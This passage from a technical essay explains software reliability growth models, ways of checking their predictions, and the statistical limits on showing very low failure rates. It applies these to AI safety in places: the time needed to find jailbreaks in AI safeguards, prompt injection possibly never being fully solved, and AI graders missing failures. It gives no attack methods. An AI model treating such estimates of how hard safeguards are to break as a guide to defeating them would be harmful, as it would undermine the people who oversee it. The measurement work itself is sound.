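The Littlewood–Verrall model has no *N*, so the modelled program never runs out of faults. Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, calls a model finite-failure if the expected number of failures approaches a limit as testing continues, and infinite-failure if that number grows without bound. The Goel–Okumoto model is finite, with the limit *a*. Two well-known infinite models have no such limit but still assume that failures arrive at random at a rate that depends only on time.

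John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto published the logarithmic model in 1984. They assumed that the failure rate falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far, μ:

λ = λ₀e^(−θμ).

If θ is 0.02, each expected failure lowers the rate by about 2% of its current value. In the Goel–Okumoto model, by contrast, each one lowers it by the same absolute amount, so the rate eventually reaches zero. Because λ is the rate at which μ grows, the assumption is a differential equation, whose solution is

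μ(*t*) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*), with failure rate λ(*t*) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θ*t*).

The experimental results in *Software reliability* fit the assumption quite closely, since the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly as the number of corrected errors rose.

The logarithmic model's unlimited number of faults need not be taken literally. Barendregt and van Pul show that Littlewood's 1981 model approaches a failure rate of exactly the same form if *N* grows without limit while the average size of a fault shrinks in proportion, which keeps the initial failure rate finite. The logarithmic model can therefore represent a program with so many tiny faults that testers will never come close to finding them all.

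The Duane–Crow model is older and came from hardware. In 1964 James Duane noticed that the cumulative number of failures in equipment under development followed a power of the testing time, and in the 1970s Larry Crow added the assumption that failures form a Poisson process. The expected number of failures and the failure rate are

μ(*t*) = κ*t*^γ and λ(*t*) = κγ*t*^(γ−1).

The program improves if γ is below one, stays the same if γ equals one and gets worse if γ is above one. Abdel-Ghaly points out two flaws that he considers minor: the rate is infinite at the start of testing, and it falls to zero if testing continues forever. Neither can be true of a real program, but the curve may still describe the period in between well.

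The model is easy to fit. If *n* failures have occurred at times *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*, the maximum likelihood estimate of γ is *n*/Σ ln(*Tₙ*/*Tᵢ*), and the current failure rate is γ*n*/*Tₙ*. If a program's first five gaps are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 hours, it has failed at 1, 3, 7, 14 and 25 hours, so γ is 0.70 and the current rate is 0.14 per hour, or about one failure every seven hours. Fitting the Jelinski–Moranda model to the same five gaps gave an estimate of no remaining faults. Five failures are too few to choose between these estimates, and the only reason to prefer the seven-hour one is that it seems more believable for a program that has just failed.

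### The residual when the supply has no end

In an infinite-failure model, the number of residual faults is infinite or undefined, so the fraction of faults that testers have found has no meaning. The failure rate at the end of testing, λ(*t*), and the expected number of failures in a further period of use *s*, μ(*t* + *s*) − μ(*t*), are both still finite, so "residual" has to refer to one of these quantities.

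In data from Littlewood and Strigini, testers of a command and control system had seen 40 failures after 6,380 units of execution time and 130 after 74,364. The Goel–Okumoto, Musa–Okumoto and Duane–Crow curves each have two parameters, so each can pass exactly through both points. The curves differ between the points and differ much more after the second.

| | Observed | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto | Duane–Crow |
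|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by time 29,361 | 90 | 107 | 92 | 83 |
| Failures by time 49,416 | 110 | 124 | 113 | 107 |
| Time per failure at the current rate | – | 9,000 | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| Further failures if total testing grows tenfold | – | 2 | 100 | 260 |
| Extra testing needed to halve the failure rate | – | 12,000 | 79,000 | 208,000 |

The last twenty failures came about 1,250 units apart on average, so the Goel–Okumoto figure of 9,000 is far too optimistic. That curve is also the furthest from the points in the middle. The logarithmic curve is the closest to them, but fitting a curve through two points is crude, and one program is weak evidence about others.

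The two infinite models' estimates of the current failure rate differ by less than half, but their estimates of the failures still to come and of the testing needed to halve the rate differ by a factor of about 2.6. All three curves agree exactly at the 130th failure. Their long-range forecasts differ because modellers chose different shapes for them, and the early data constrain that choice only weakly.

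Infinite models remove one obstacle to applying this approach to AI, because a failure rate that keeps falling but never reaches zero is compatible with OpenAI's view that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. The important question is then how much testing each further improvement takes. In the logarithmic model, once testing has gone on for a while, halving the failure rate requires roughly doubling the total testing, which also limits how low a rate anyone can hope to demonstrate.

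## How the models' predictions are tested

A growth model can match a program's past failures closely and still forecast the next ones badly, so engineers judge it by its predictions. No model has turned out to be best for every program. Abdel-Ghaly ran ten models on eighteen records of the times between failures and found no "best buy" among them. He advised engineers to try several models on their own data and use one that has predicted that program's failures well so far. In 1986, he, P. Y. Chan and Bev Littlewood published the methods for checking how well a model has predicted.

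### Is there a trend at all?

Before fitting a growth model, engineers often use the Laplace test to check whether failures are becoming rarer. It compares the average failure time with the midpoint of the testing period. If the failure rate is constant, failures are spread evenly over the period and the two should be close. If the program is improving, more of the failures come early, so the average falls before the midpoint.

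For a test that stops at the *n*-th failure, the statistic is

*U* = (*M* − *Tₙ*/2) / (*Tₙ*/√(12(*n* − 1))),

where *Tₙ* is the time of the last failure and *M* is the average time of the others. With a constant rate, *U* follows roughly a standard normal distribution, so it falls below −1.64 only about 5% of the time.

For the program that failed at 1, 3, 7, 14 and 25 hours, *M* is 6.25, half of *Tₙ* is 12.5, and *U* is −1.73, which is just enough to suggest improvement. For the program that failed at 4, 5, 12, 14 and 15 hours, *U* is +0.58, which shows no sign of improvement.

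*U* is negative exactly when the Jelinski–Moranda model gives a finite estimate of *N*. A finite estimate therefore requires only that the gaps between failures tend to lengthen, however slightly, whereas the Laplace test checks whether that tendency is stronger than chance would explain. The test can usually detect a tenfold fall in the failure rate during testing from fewer than ten failures, but it needs about 70 to detect a halving.

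The test cannot show why failures became rarer. The repairs may have worked, or the testers may have moved on to easier cases.

### Predicting one failure at a time

To test a model's predictions, an engineer fits it to the early failures, predicts the time until the next failure, and compares the prediction with what happened. The engineer then adds the observed time to the data, refits the model and predicts the following one. Every prediction uses only the data that would have been available at the time.

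Abdel-Ghaly preferred testing the predictions to checking each model's assumptions because a prediction also depends on how the engineer estimates the parameters and uses them to make a forecast. A realistic model can still predict badly if either step is done poorly.

Each prediction is a whole probability distribution for the next gap, but the program supplies only one gap to compare it with. The u-plot gets round this by pooling many predictions. For each one, the engineer calculates *u*, the probability that the model gave to a gap no longer than the one that occurred. For an exponential prediction with mean *m* and an actual gap *t*, *u* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). Here are five invented predictions:

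| Predicted mean gap (hours) | Actual gap (hours) | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 24 | 0.70 |

If the predictions are right, the values of *u* will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1 and about half below 0.5. The u-plot shows the fraction of values at or below each level, so correct predictions should give a line close to the diagonal. In this example, four of the five values are at or below 0.45, so the plot is at 0.80 where the diagonal is at 0.45. This difference of 0.35 is the largest vertical gap between the two lines, called the Kolmogorov distance. The plot is above the diagonal because the failures mostly came sooner than predicted, which means the model was too optimistic.

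A large distance may also be due to chance. With five predictions, the distance has to exceed 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. For larger numbers of predictions, *n*, the threshold is about 1.36/√*n*. If a model's predicted gaps are always twice as long as they should be, the distance is about 0.25, and it takes about 30 predictions for that to be significant. If the predicted gaps are 25% too long, the distance is about 0.08, and it takes around 280.

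Abdel-Ghaly applied the method to Musa's System 1, a record of 136 failures. He used the first 35 to fit the models initially and predicted the rest one by one. The Jelinski–Moranda predictions were too optimistic, with a distance of 0.19, and the Littlewood–Verrall predictions were too pessimistic, with a distance of 0.14. Both distances were statistically significant. Littlewood's 1981 model had a distance of 0.08, which was not significant.

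### Errors that change over time

A model that is too optimistic early in testing and too pessimistic later can produce a good u-plot because the errors cancel out. The y-plot reveals this by keeping the predictions in sequence. The engineer converts each *u* into −ln(1 − *u*), which should average one throughout if the predictions are right, and plots the running total as a fraction of the final total. The points should be evenly spaced, and a bend means the errors have changed.

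In the invented example, the converted values are 0.3, 0.125, 0.6, 0.25 and 1.2. The first four make up 52% of the total instead of the expected 80%, though mostly because of the single long gap at the end.

On System 1, the Jelinski–Moranda model gave 24 values of *u* above 0.5 in its first 55 predictions, close to the expected half, but only 10 in the last 46. The model became much too optimistic after about the ninetieth failure. The slope of the y-plot also changed at that point, but the plot's overall distance from the diagonal was not statistically significant, so an engineer who looked only at the significance test would have missed the change.

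### Comparing two models

Predictions can pass both checks and still be useless. The statistician Douglas Miller showed this with a predictor that ignores everything except the last one or two gaps. Its forecasts vary wildly, but they are too high about as often as too low. On System 1, it did better on both the u-plot and the y-plot than the Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall models.

Prequential likelihood is the product of the probability densities that a model gave, in advance, to each observed gap between failures. A model scores well if it repeatedly gave high density to the gaps that occurred, so bias and needless fluctuation in its predictions both lower the score. The score means little by itself, but the ratio of two models' scores indicates which has predicted better.

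In the example with five invented predictions, suppose a rival model always predicts a mean gap of 8 hours. Its score is 1.17 times the first model's, a difference too small to justify choosing either. On System 1, after a hundred predictions, the ratio of the scores was about six million to one in favour of the Jelinski–Moranda model over Miller's predictor.

Choosing between two serious models takes longer. Abdel-Ghaly reports the ratio for the Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall models at every tenth failure. The ratio was about ten to one for Littlewood–Verrall after 75 failures, but 6.5 to one for Jelinski–Moranda after 95. The result wasn't clear until the 115th failure, when the ratio was more than 500 to one for Littlewood–Verrall. AISI's two search times for leading AI systems are far too few for any of these checks.

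Even a fairly long failure record may not show which model predicts best. On a record of 86 failures, nine of the ten models had similar scores. The exception, the Goel–Okumoto model, was too pessimistic on this record, though it had been too optimistic on System 1. Nearly all the models did well on a British Aerospace record of 207 failures. The Jelinski–Moranda family, which assumes that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate, did worse than other models on most of the records.

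### Correcting a model with its own errors

If a model's predictions are consistently biased, its u-plot can be used to correct them. Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell published this method, called recalibration, in 1990. Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, describes it as letting a model learn from its past errors.

Suppose the model in the invented example now predicts another mean gap of 20 hours, which implies an even chance of a failure within 14 hours. The middle value of *u* so far is 0.26, so about half of the past failures came by the time the model's predicted chance of failure reached 26%. The new prediction reaches 26% at 6 hours, so the recalibrated forecast is an even chance of a failure within 6 hours.

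A real correction would need many more than five predictions. It also depends on the next prediction error resembling the earlier ones, so the best candidates are models with a poor u-plot and a good y-plot. For this reason, Abdel-Ghaly suggested recalibrating the Littlewood–Verrall model on System 1.

He also warned that a model that predicts the next failure well may not predict other things well, such as how long it will take to reach a target reliability. It may also predict the number of remaining faults poorly.

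### Defects after shipment at Tandem

Wood could check forecasts of remaining defects because Tandem recorded the defects found in the year after each release. He fitted the Goel–Okumoto model to the defects found in testing, measuring time in execution hours. To protect confidential data, he rescaled the counts so that the total found in testing Release 1 was 100.

| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in the first year |
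|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four individual forecasts are very close. The exception is Release 2, a preliminary version that very few customers used, so its eight defects may reflect how little people ran it more than how many faults it contained. Wood then treated Releases 2 and 3 as one program to which developers had added code partway through testing, and got a much better forecast. He says he made such adjustments during testing and not with hindsight, but also that the overestimate for Release 2 led him to look at that release more closely. He preferred his method of fitting partly because it agreed slightly better with what customers later found. The table is therefore encouraging, but not a clean test of forecasts made in advance.

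The predictions also depended heavily on the choice of model. Wood fitted nine models to the same twenty weeks of data from Release 1. Their estimates of the total number of defects ranged from 102 to 462, which implies that between 2 and 362 were still to be found, when the actual number still to be found was 34. The estimate of 462 came from a version of Littlewood's 1981 model, which had the best prequential likelihood on System 1.

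Wood considered a model useful only if its estimate of total defects became stable, changing by no more than about 10% from week to week. Most of the nine models met this requirement at about the same stage of testing, but their estimates were very different, so a stable estimate is poor evidence of accuracy.

Even a single model gave a wide range of predictions. Near the end of testing Release 4, one method of fitting gave 90% confidence limits of 51 and 106 for the total number of defects. Testers had found 42 by then, which implied that between 9 and 64 remained. Nine more turned up in the following year, matching the lower limit.

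### Why the same past allows different remainders

Collecting more data of the same kind may not bring these estimates together. Suppose that the pattern of use does not change and every fix works. A fault of size φ then survives to time *t* with probability e^(−φ*t*), as in Littlewood's 1981 model, so the program's expected failure rate is

*r*(*t*) = Σ φᵢe^(−φᵢ*t*).

This curve is completely monotone, meaning that it falls, its slope becomes less steep, and each further derivative also has the opposite sign to the one before. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes a paper by Miller and Ariela Sofer that summarises Miller's earlier proof of this result and of its converse, that virtually any completely monotone curve is the failure rate of some possible collection of faults. Sofer and Miller conclude that nobody can justify predictions from just one family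 of curves.

Faults too small to show up in testing illustrate the problem. Suppose two programs are identical except that one also has 100 faults that each cause a failure every 100,000 hours, while the other has a million faults that each cause one every billion hours. Either set adds 0.001 failures per hour, or about one failure in a 1,000-hour test. No analysis of that test could tell the programs apart, although the second has 10,000 times as many of these extra faults. Forecasts for the next 1,000 hours would be practically the same and would be right for both programs. Over the next million hours, however, if each fault is fixed after its first failure, the first program's extra faults would cause about 100 failures and the second's about 1,000.

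Sofer and Miller predict failure rates without a fixed formula. They find the completely monotone sequence closest to the observed failure rates, then calculate its highest and lowest possible continuations. Every continuation between these limits fits the past equally well. They check only the first three or four of the sign conditions that define complete monotonicity, because the rest make little difference to the fit.

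If all the conditions hold and the failure rate is now 0.1 per hour, falling by 0.001 per hour every hour, the lowest possible continuation is the exponential curve of the Goel–Okumoto model. That model assumes that all faults are the same size, and any variation in size would make the rate fall more slowly. The highest possible continuation is almost flat. The expected number of failures is therefore between 0.95 and 1.0 over the next ten hours, between 10 and 100 over the next 1,000 hours, and between 10 and 1,000 over the next 10,000 hours.

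The earlier failures would narrow these limits somewhat, and uncertainty about the current rate and its slope would widen them. But a short-range forecast depends mostly on the current rate, which the data determine fairly well, while the residual fault count depends on the far end of the curve. A model's record can therefore justify trusting its predictions of the next failure but not its estimate of how many faults remain. Recalibration cannot improve that estimate because it needs past predictions whose outcomes are known, and nobody learns how many faults a program really had.

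### Jones's reassessment

Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reviewed the research in 2025. In *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models*, he concluded that nobody yet has a good enough model for the chance of encountering a fault in an hour of operation, and that the problem may have no solution. His main objection is that most failure times come from testing that probably prioritizes finding faults over imitating how customers use the software. A model might pass every check on such data and still be wrong about how often customers will see a failure.

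In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Jones (2025) also told a system safety mailing list that he had found no paper comparing the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood replied that he had published ways of making this comparison about forty years earlier. Jones had overlooked that work, but its results partly support him, since Abdel-Ghaly also found no model he could recommend in general. Without such a model, Littlewood would try several existing ones and check them on the data at hand, whereas Jones was looking for one good enough to use on other programs.

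According to Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024), researchers built nearly all the models on data from systems of the 1960s and 1970s, and too little data has been published to show that any model is consistently better than the others. Littlewood, who stopped working on growth models many years ago, thought the newer ones were only very slightly more accurate.

Jones has since analyzed programs written by AI coding agents, using results from an experiment that ran each program on a million inputs. His earlier post about them appears on the same page as Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026). In one program, the gaps between wrong outputs were close to the exponential distribution that a constant failure rate would produce, but the small difference was statistically significant. A mixture of two rates fit the gaps better, with an average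 gap of 482 inputs for a tenth of the cases and 2,735 for the rest. Nobody was repairing these programs, so the result supports the models' assumption about what happens between repairs but doesn't test their account of how reliability grows. The programs were only about 500 lines long and did a single job, and Jones expects larger ones to need much more complicated models. In another post on that page, he writes that reliable fault prediction is almost impossible without knowing how many people use a program and what they do with it.

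## How low a failure rate the evidence can establish

A growth model can estimate a program's current failure rate fairly well, but engineers sometimes need to show that the rate is extremely low. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that this is impossible for complex software until it has been in use for a very long time. They argued that better models would not help, because testing yields too little information. The most frequently quoted requirement, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

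### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini used the example of the command and control system whose testers saw 130 failures. They estimated the mean time to the next failure with a growth model, making a new estimate after every tenth failure from the fortieth on.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Test time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
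| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, roughly as the square root of the test time. If that continued, reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 units would take about 5 million units of testing, some 70 times as much as the testers had done.

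This happens because faults differ in size and testers remove the large ones early. The result comes from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen the same pattern in their own work. A better model might estimate the mean more accurately, but the testers would still have to wait just as long for the evidence.

### The worst case after a given amount of testing

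*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives an upper bound on the expected failure rate after a given amount of testing, whatever the sizes of the faults.

A fault of size λ survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−λ*t*). If it survives, it adds λ to the failure rate, so its expected contribution is λe^(−λ*t*). A large fault contributes little because testers have almost certainly found it, and a small fault contributes little because it rarely causes a failure. The worst size is somewhere in between, where the derivative is zero:

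d/dλ [λe^(−λ*t*)] = (1 − λ*t*)e^(−λ*t*) = 0.

The solution is λ = 1/*t*, which makes the contribution 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. The figures for a single fault after 1,000 hours of testing are as follows.

| Fault size (failures per hour) | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 0.003 | 5% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 368 |
| 0.0003 | 74% | 222 |
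| 0.0001 | 90% | 90 |

A program that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e*t*). For 100 faults and 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.037 failures per hour, or one every 27 hours.

A program with 100 faults, each with a failure rate of 0.005 per hour, reaches the bound after 200 hours, when its expected failure rate and the bound are both 0.18 per hour. By 900 hours its expected rate is 0.006, far below the bound of 0.041. The bound applies only to the average, so an individual program can exceed it by chance. If all 100 faults had the worst-case failure rate for a 1,000-hour test, about 37 of them would remain, give or take ten.

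The calculation doesn't use the recorded failures, so a developer can do it before testing starts, but it requires a value for *N*. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, concede that it is hard to be confident in any estimate of *N*, and that the bound is invalid if testers find more faults than estimated. A very large *N* also makes the bound useless, and a model with an infinite supply of faults has no bound. For example, a million faults that each cause one failure every billion hours together produce 0.001 failures per hour, but the bound after 1,000 hours is 368 per hour.

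Engineers can also rearrange the formula to find the smallest *N* consistent with an estimated failure rate. For the command and control system, this minimum is e times the last column of the table. Even the minimum tripled during testing, from about 60 faults at the 40th failure to about 190 at the 130th.

The bound assumes that the operational profile stays the same and that developers fix each fault at its first failure without affecting the others. If a fault causes *d* failures on average before developers fix it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*t*). For example, if half of all fixes fail, *d* is 2 and the bound doubles from 0.037 to 0.074. This correction doesn't cover fixes that add new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems with a long history of fixes reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good, so further repairs to such a system would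 not keep lowering its failure rate.

Knowing more about fault sizes can lower the bound. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound for programs whose fault sizes follow a log-normal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve.

### Why large programs improve so slowly

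A single fault's chance of surviving falls exponentially with testing, but the failure rate of a large program falls much more slowly, roughly as *k*/*t*, where *t* is testing time and *k* is a constant. Brady, Anderson and Ball tried to explain this in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, using methods from thermodynamics. They did not know of Bishop and Bloomfield's similar result.

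Their explanation is that a large program has faults of very many sizes. If the density of faults at size ε is *k*/ε, there are equal numbers between 0.001 and 0.01 per hour, between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on down. Adding up the contributions of the surviving faults gives

∫ ε × (*k*/ε) × e^(−ε*t*) dε = *k*/*t*.

However long software has been tested, it still contains faults of about the size that most reduces reliability at that point. Doubling the mean time to failure therefore requires doubling the total testing time, as in the logarithmic model. Brady and colleagues conclude that achieving a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours requires at least 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more.

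They support the *k*/ε pattern with Adams's IBM data, but say the pattern fits only the smaller faults. For larger faults, the density follows ε^(−1.5), which would make the failure rate fall only as 1/√*t*. The command and control system improved at about this slower pace, so 1/*t* may overestimate how fast the failure rate falls in the earlier stages of testing.

### When the environment changes

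Brady and colleagues named their paper after Murphy's law because they found that testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests applied. The rest remain, and a change in how people use the program may trigger them. They write that a tester's measurements give almost no information about how the program will perform for a customer with different inputs. In their experience, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but important bugs turn up quite quickly when the program passes to another tester. They therefore recommend having different testers work in parallel.

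Bishop and Bloomfield's bound has the same weakness. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) shows field data from a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests the teleswitch may have moved from field trials to full service at that point.

Bishop also estimates how much a change of use can raise the bound. In his example, a program has a shared opening section and two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users split their runs evenly. The less-tested branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the bound for the whole program rises by a factor of 17. If the original bound was one failure every 27 hours, the new bound is one about every hour and a half. If the testers had split their runs evenly, no change in the users' choice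 of branch would have raised the bound.

The calculation assumes that faults are equally likely in every line of code and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. The calculation has no obvious equivalent for a language model, which does not have separate branches of code for different requests.

### Running without a failure

Assessors of a safety-critical program who distrust the trend can count only the time since the latest fix as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence we should have in a program after it runs for *t*₀ hours without a failure.

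They begin with an assessor who has almost no opinion about the program and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A program with rate λ runs for *t*₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*t*₀). By Bayes's rule, the assessor's distribution for λ then has density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). To find the chance of a further *t* hours without a failure, the assessor averages e^(−λ*t*) over this distribution:

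∫ e^(−λ*t*) × *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running for the same time again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 91% chance of another 100 failure-free hours, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without a failure.

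Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a program was made. But nearly all of an assessor's confidence then has to come from that prior knowledge. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To do so, the assessor must already believe before testing that the chance is 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

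Classical statistics gives similar figures. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that an emergency system must handle 4,602 demands without failing before one can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many demands. The corresponding figure for the strictest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is 4.6 billion failure-free hours.

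The same arithmetic applies to hours spent searching for flaws in AI safeguards. Suppose testers start with almost no knowledge of how often a patched system fails, then attack it for 100 hours without finding a jailbreak. They should expect an even chance of finding one in the next 100 hours if they keep searching in the same way.

Some engineers consider even these modest claims too generous. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing and then failed the next day. They also describe a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use. The calculation requires a constant chance of failure, which neither program has. Hours are arguably the wrong measure of exposure for the calendar program, since those four years included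 no leap day, but an assessor who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to count leap days.

### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made a parallel argument at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10 billion hours. Running a single copy until it failed once would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would still take 114 years. One failure would also be far too few for a reliable estimate.

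Butler and Finelli then asked whether a growth model could shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, Nagel and Skrivan had measured how often a program failed per input as they removed its bugs. The failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, with each removal dividing it by about four on average. Butler and Finelli assumed that this improvement would continue indefinitely. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, the target is about 3 failures per million billion inputs, which the program would reach after 23 bugs. But the twenty-third bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take an average of 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

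Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a minute and testers can run it a thousand times faster, finding the last bug in the same program still takes 42 years. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would expect one failure at the target rate after only 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli point out that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it.

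These calculations concern failure rates below one in ten million hours. OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns is much easier to check, and a company with enough traffic can collect the data. Measuring how long a jailbreak takes to find requires hours of expert attack, which are much more expensive than conversation turns, so limits on testing matter at much higher failure rates.

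### What other evidence can add

Twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, although other writers often credited them with one. The failure rate that testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but with enough tests the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program checking the outputs can detect failures. The doubt about checking also applies when one AI model grades another's answers, because failures that the grader misses make the measured rate too low.

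Their other change of mind was to put more weight on how confident an assessor is in a claim. Bishop and colleagues show why this matters. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the system almost always fails if the expert is wrong. If *y* is the claimed failure probability and *x* is the doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

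*x* + *y* − *xy* = 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001 ≈ 0.01.

The expert's doubt is a thousand times larger than the claimed failure probability, so strengthening the claim to one in a billion would make almost no difference. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 by this method, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% confident in the claim.

The plan for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain required its protection software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. Reviewers then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

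A developer's track record adds only limited evidence of reliability. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, and one starts with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper puts the chance that the next will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and this estimate holds only if the new system is similar enough to the old ones for a fair comparison.

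Researchers on self-driving vehicles have tried to calculate how much evidence from one setting counts in another. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting can replace about 120 in the new one. The new setting is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related policy called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy vehicles in stages to limit early risk while evidence of safe operation builds up.

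The strongest additional evidence would be good reason to believe that a program has no relevant faults. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) contrasted assessors who rely on statistics from realistic tests with those who look for evidence of perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) combined the two approaches in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If a program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it. To be equally confident from testing alone that it will handle 10,000 demands without failing, assessors would have to show that it fails on no more than about one demand in 100,000.

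Failure-free operation makes perfection more likely. Let *p* be the initial probability that the program has no faults, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty version would survive a given period. After one such period without a failure, the chance of surviving another is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*²] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*].

Nobody knows *x*, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest chance of a second failure-free period. If *p* is 0.5, that chance is at least 83%, compared with the 50% that Littlewood and Strigini calculated by assuming almost no prior knowledge. If *p* is 0.9, it is at least 97%.

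A high value of *p* is hard to justify even for simple programs, because nobody can be certain that earlier products of the same process were free of faults. With *p* at 0.01, the guaranteed chance of a second failure-free period falls to 18%, and with *p* at zero there is no guarantee. OpenAI's view that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved implies that *p* is close to zero for that kind of failure.

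## Discovery rates when people search on purpose: security vulnerabilities

Attackers deliberately try inputs that no ordinary user would, so their discoveries do not follow the operational profile that growth models assume. The closest precedent for the search for jailbreaks is the search for security vulnerabilities, flaws that let somebody break a system's security rules. Researchers have fitted growth models to vulnerability records since 2004 but have disagreed about the results, mostly because of the data rather than the mathematics.

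People usually find vulnerabilities after release, and many of the finders have no professional connection to the product. Public databases record roughly when a flaw became known, but not how long people spent looking for it.

### OpenBSD 2.2 over 54 months

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers prioritize security and publish every change to the code. In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) collected the vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD between December 1997 and May 2002, then searched old versions of the code to determine when each was introduced and when it was fixed. He kept only flaws already present in version 2.2, released at the start of the period, so that later code could not add new flaws to the data.

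Ozment fitted seven growth models to the times between vulnerability discoveries and checked their predictions with u-plots and similar tests. The data contained either 68 or 79 vulnerabilities, depending on the counting method. Three models passed on the set of 68, but none passed on the set of 79.

| Estimate from the 68 vulnerabilities | Musa's logarithmic | Geometric | Littlewood–Verrall |
|---|---|---|---|
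| Discoveries per day at the start | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Discoveries per day at the end | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Expected days to the next discovery | 42.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities found | 58.4% | 50.5% | undefined |

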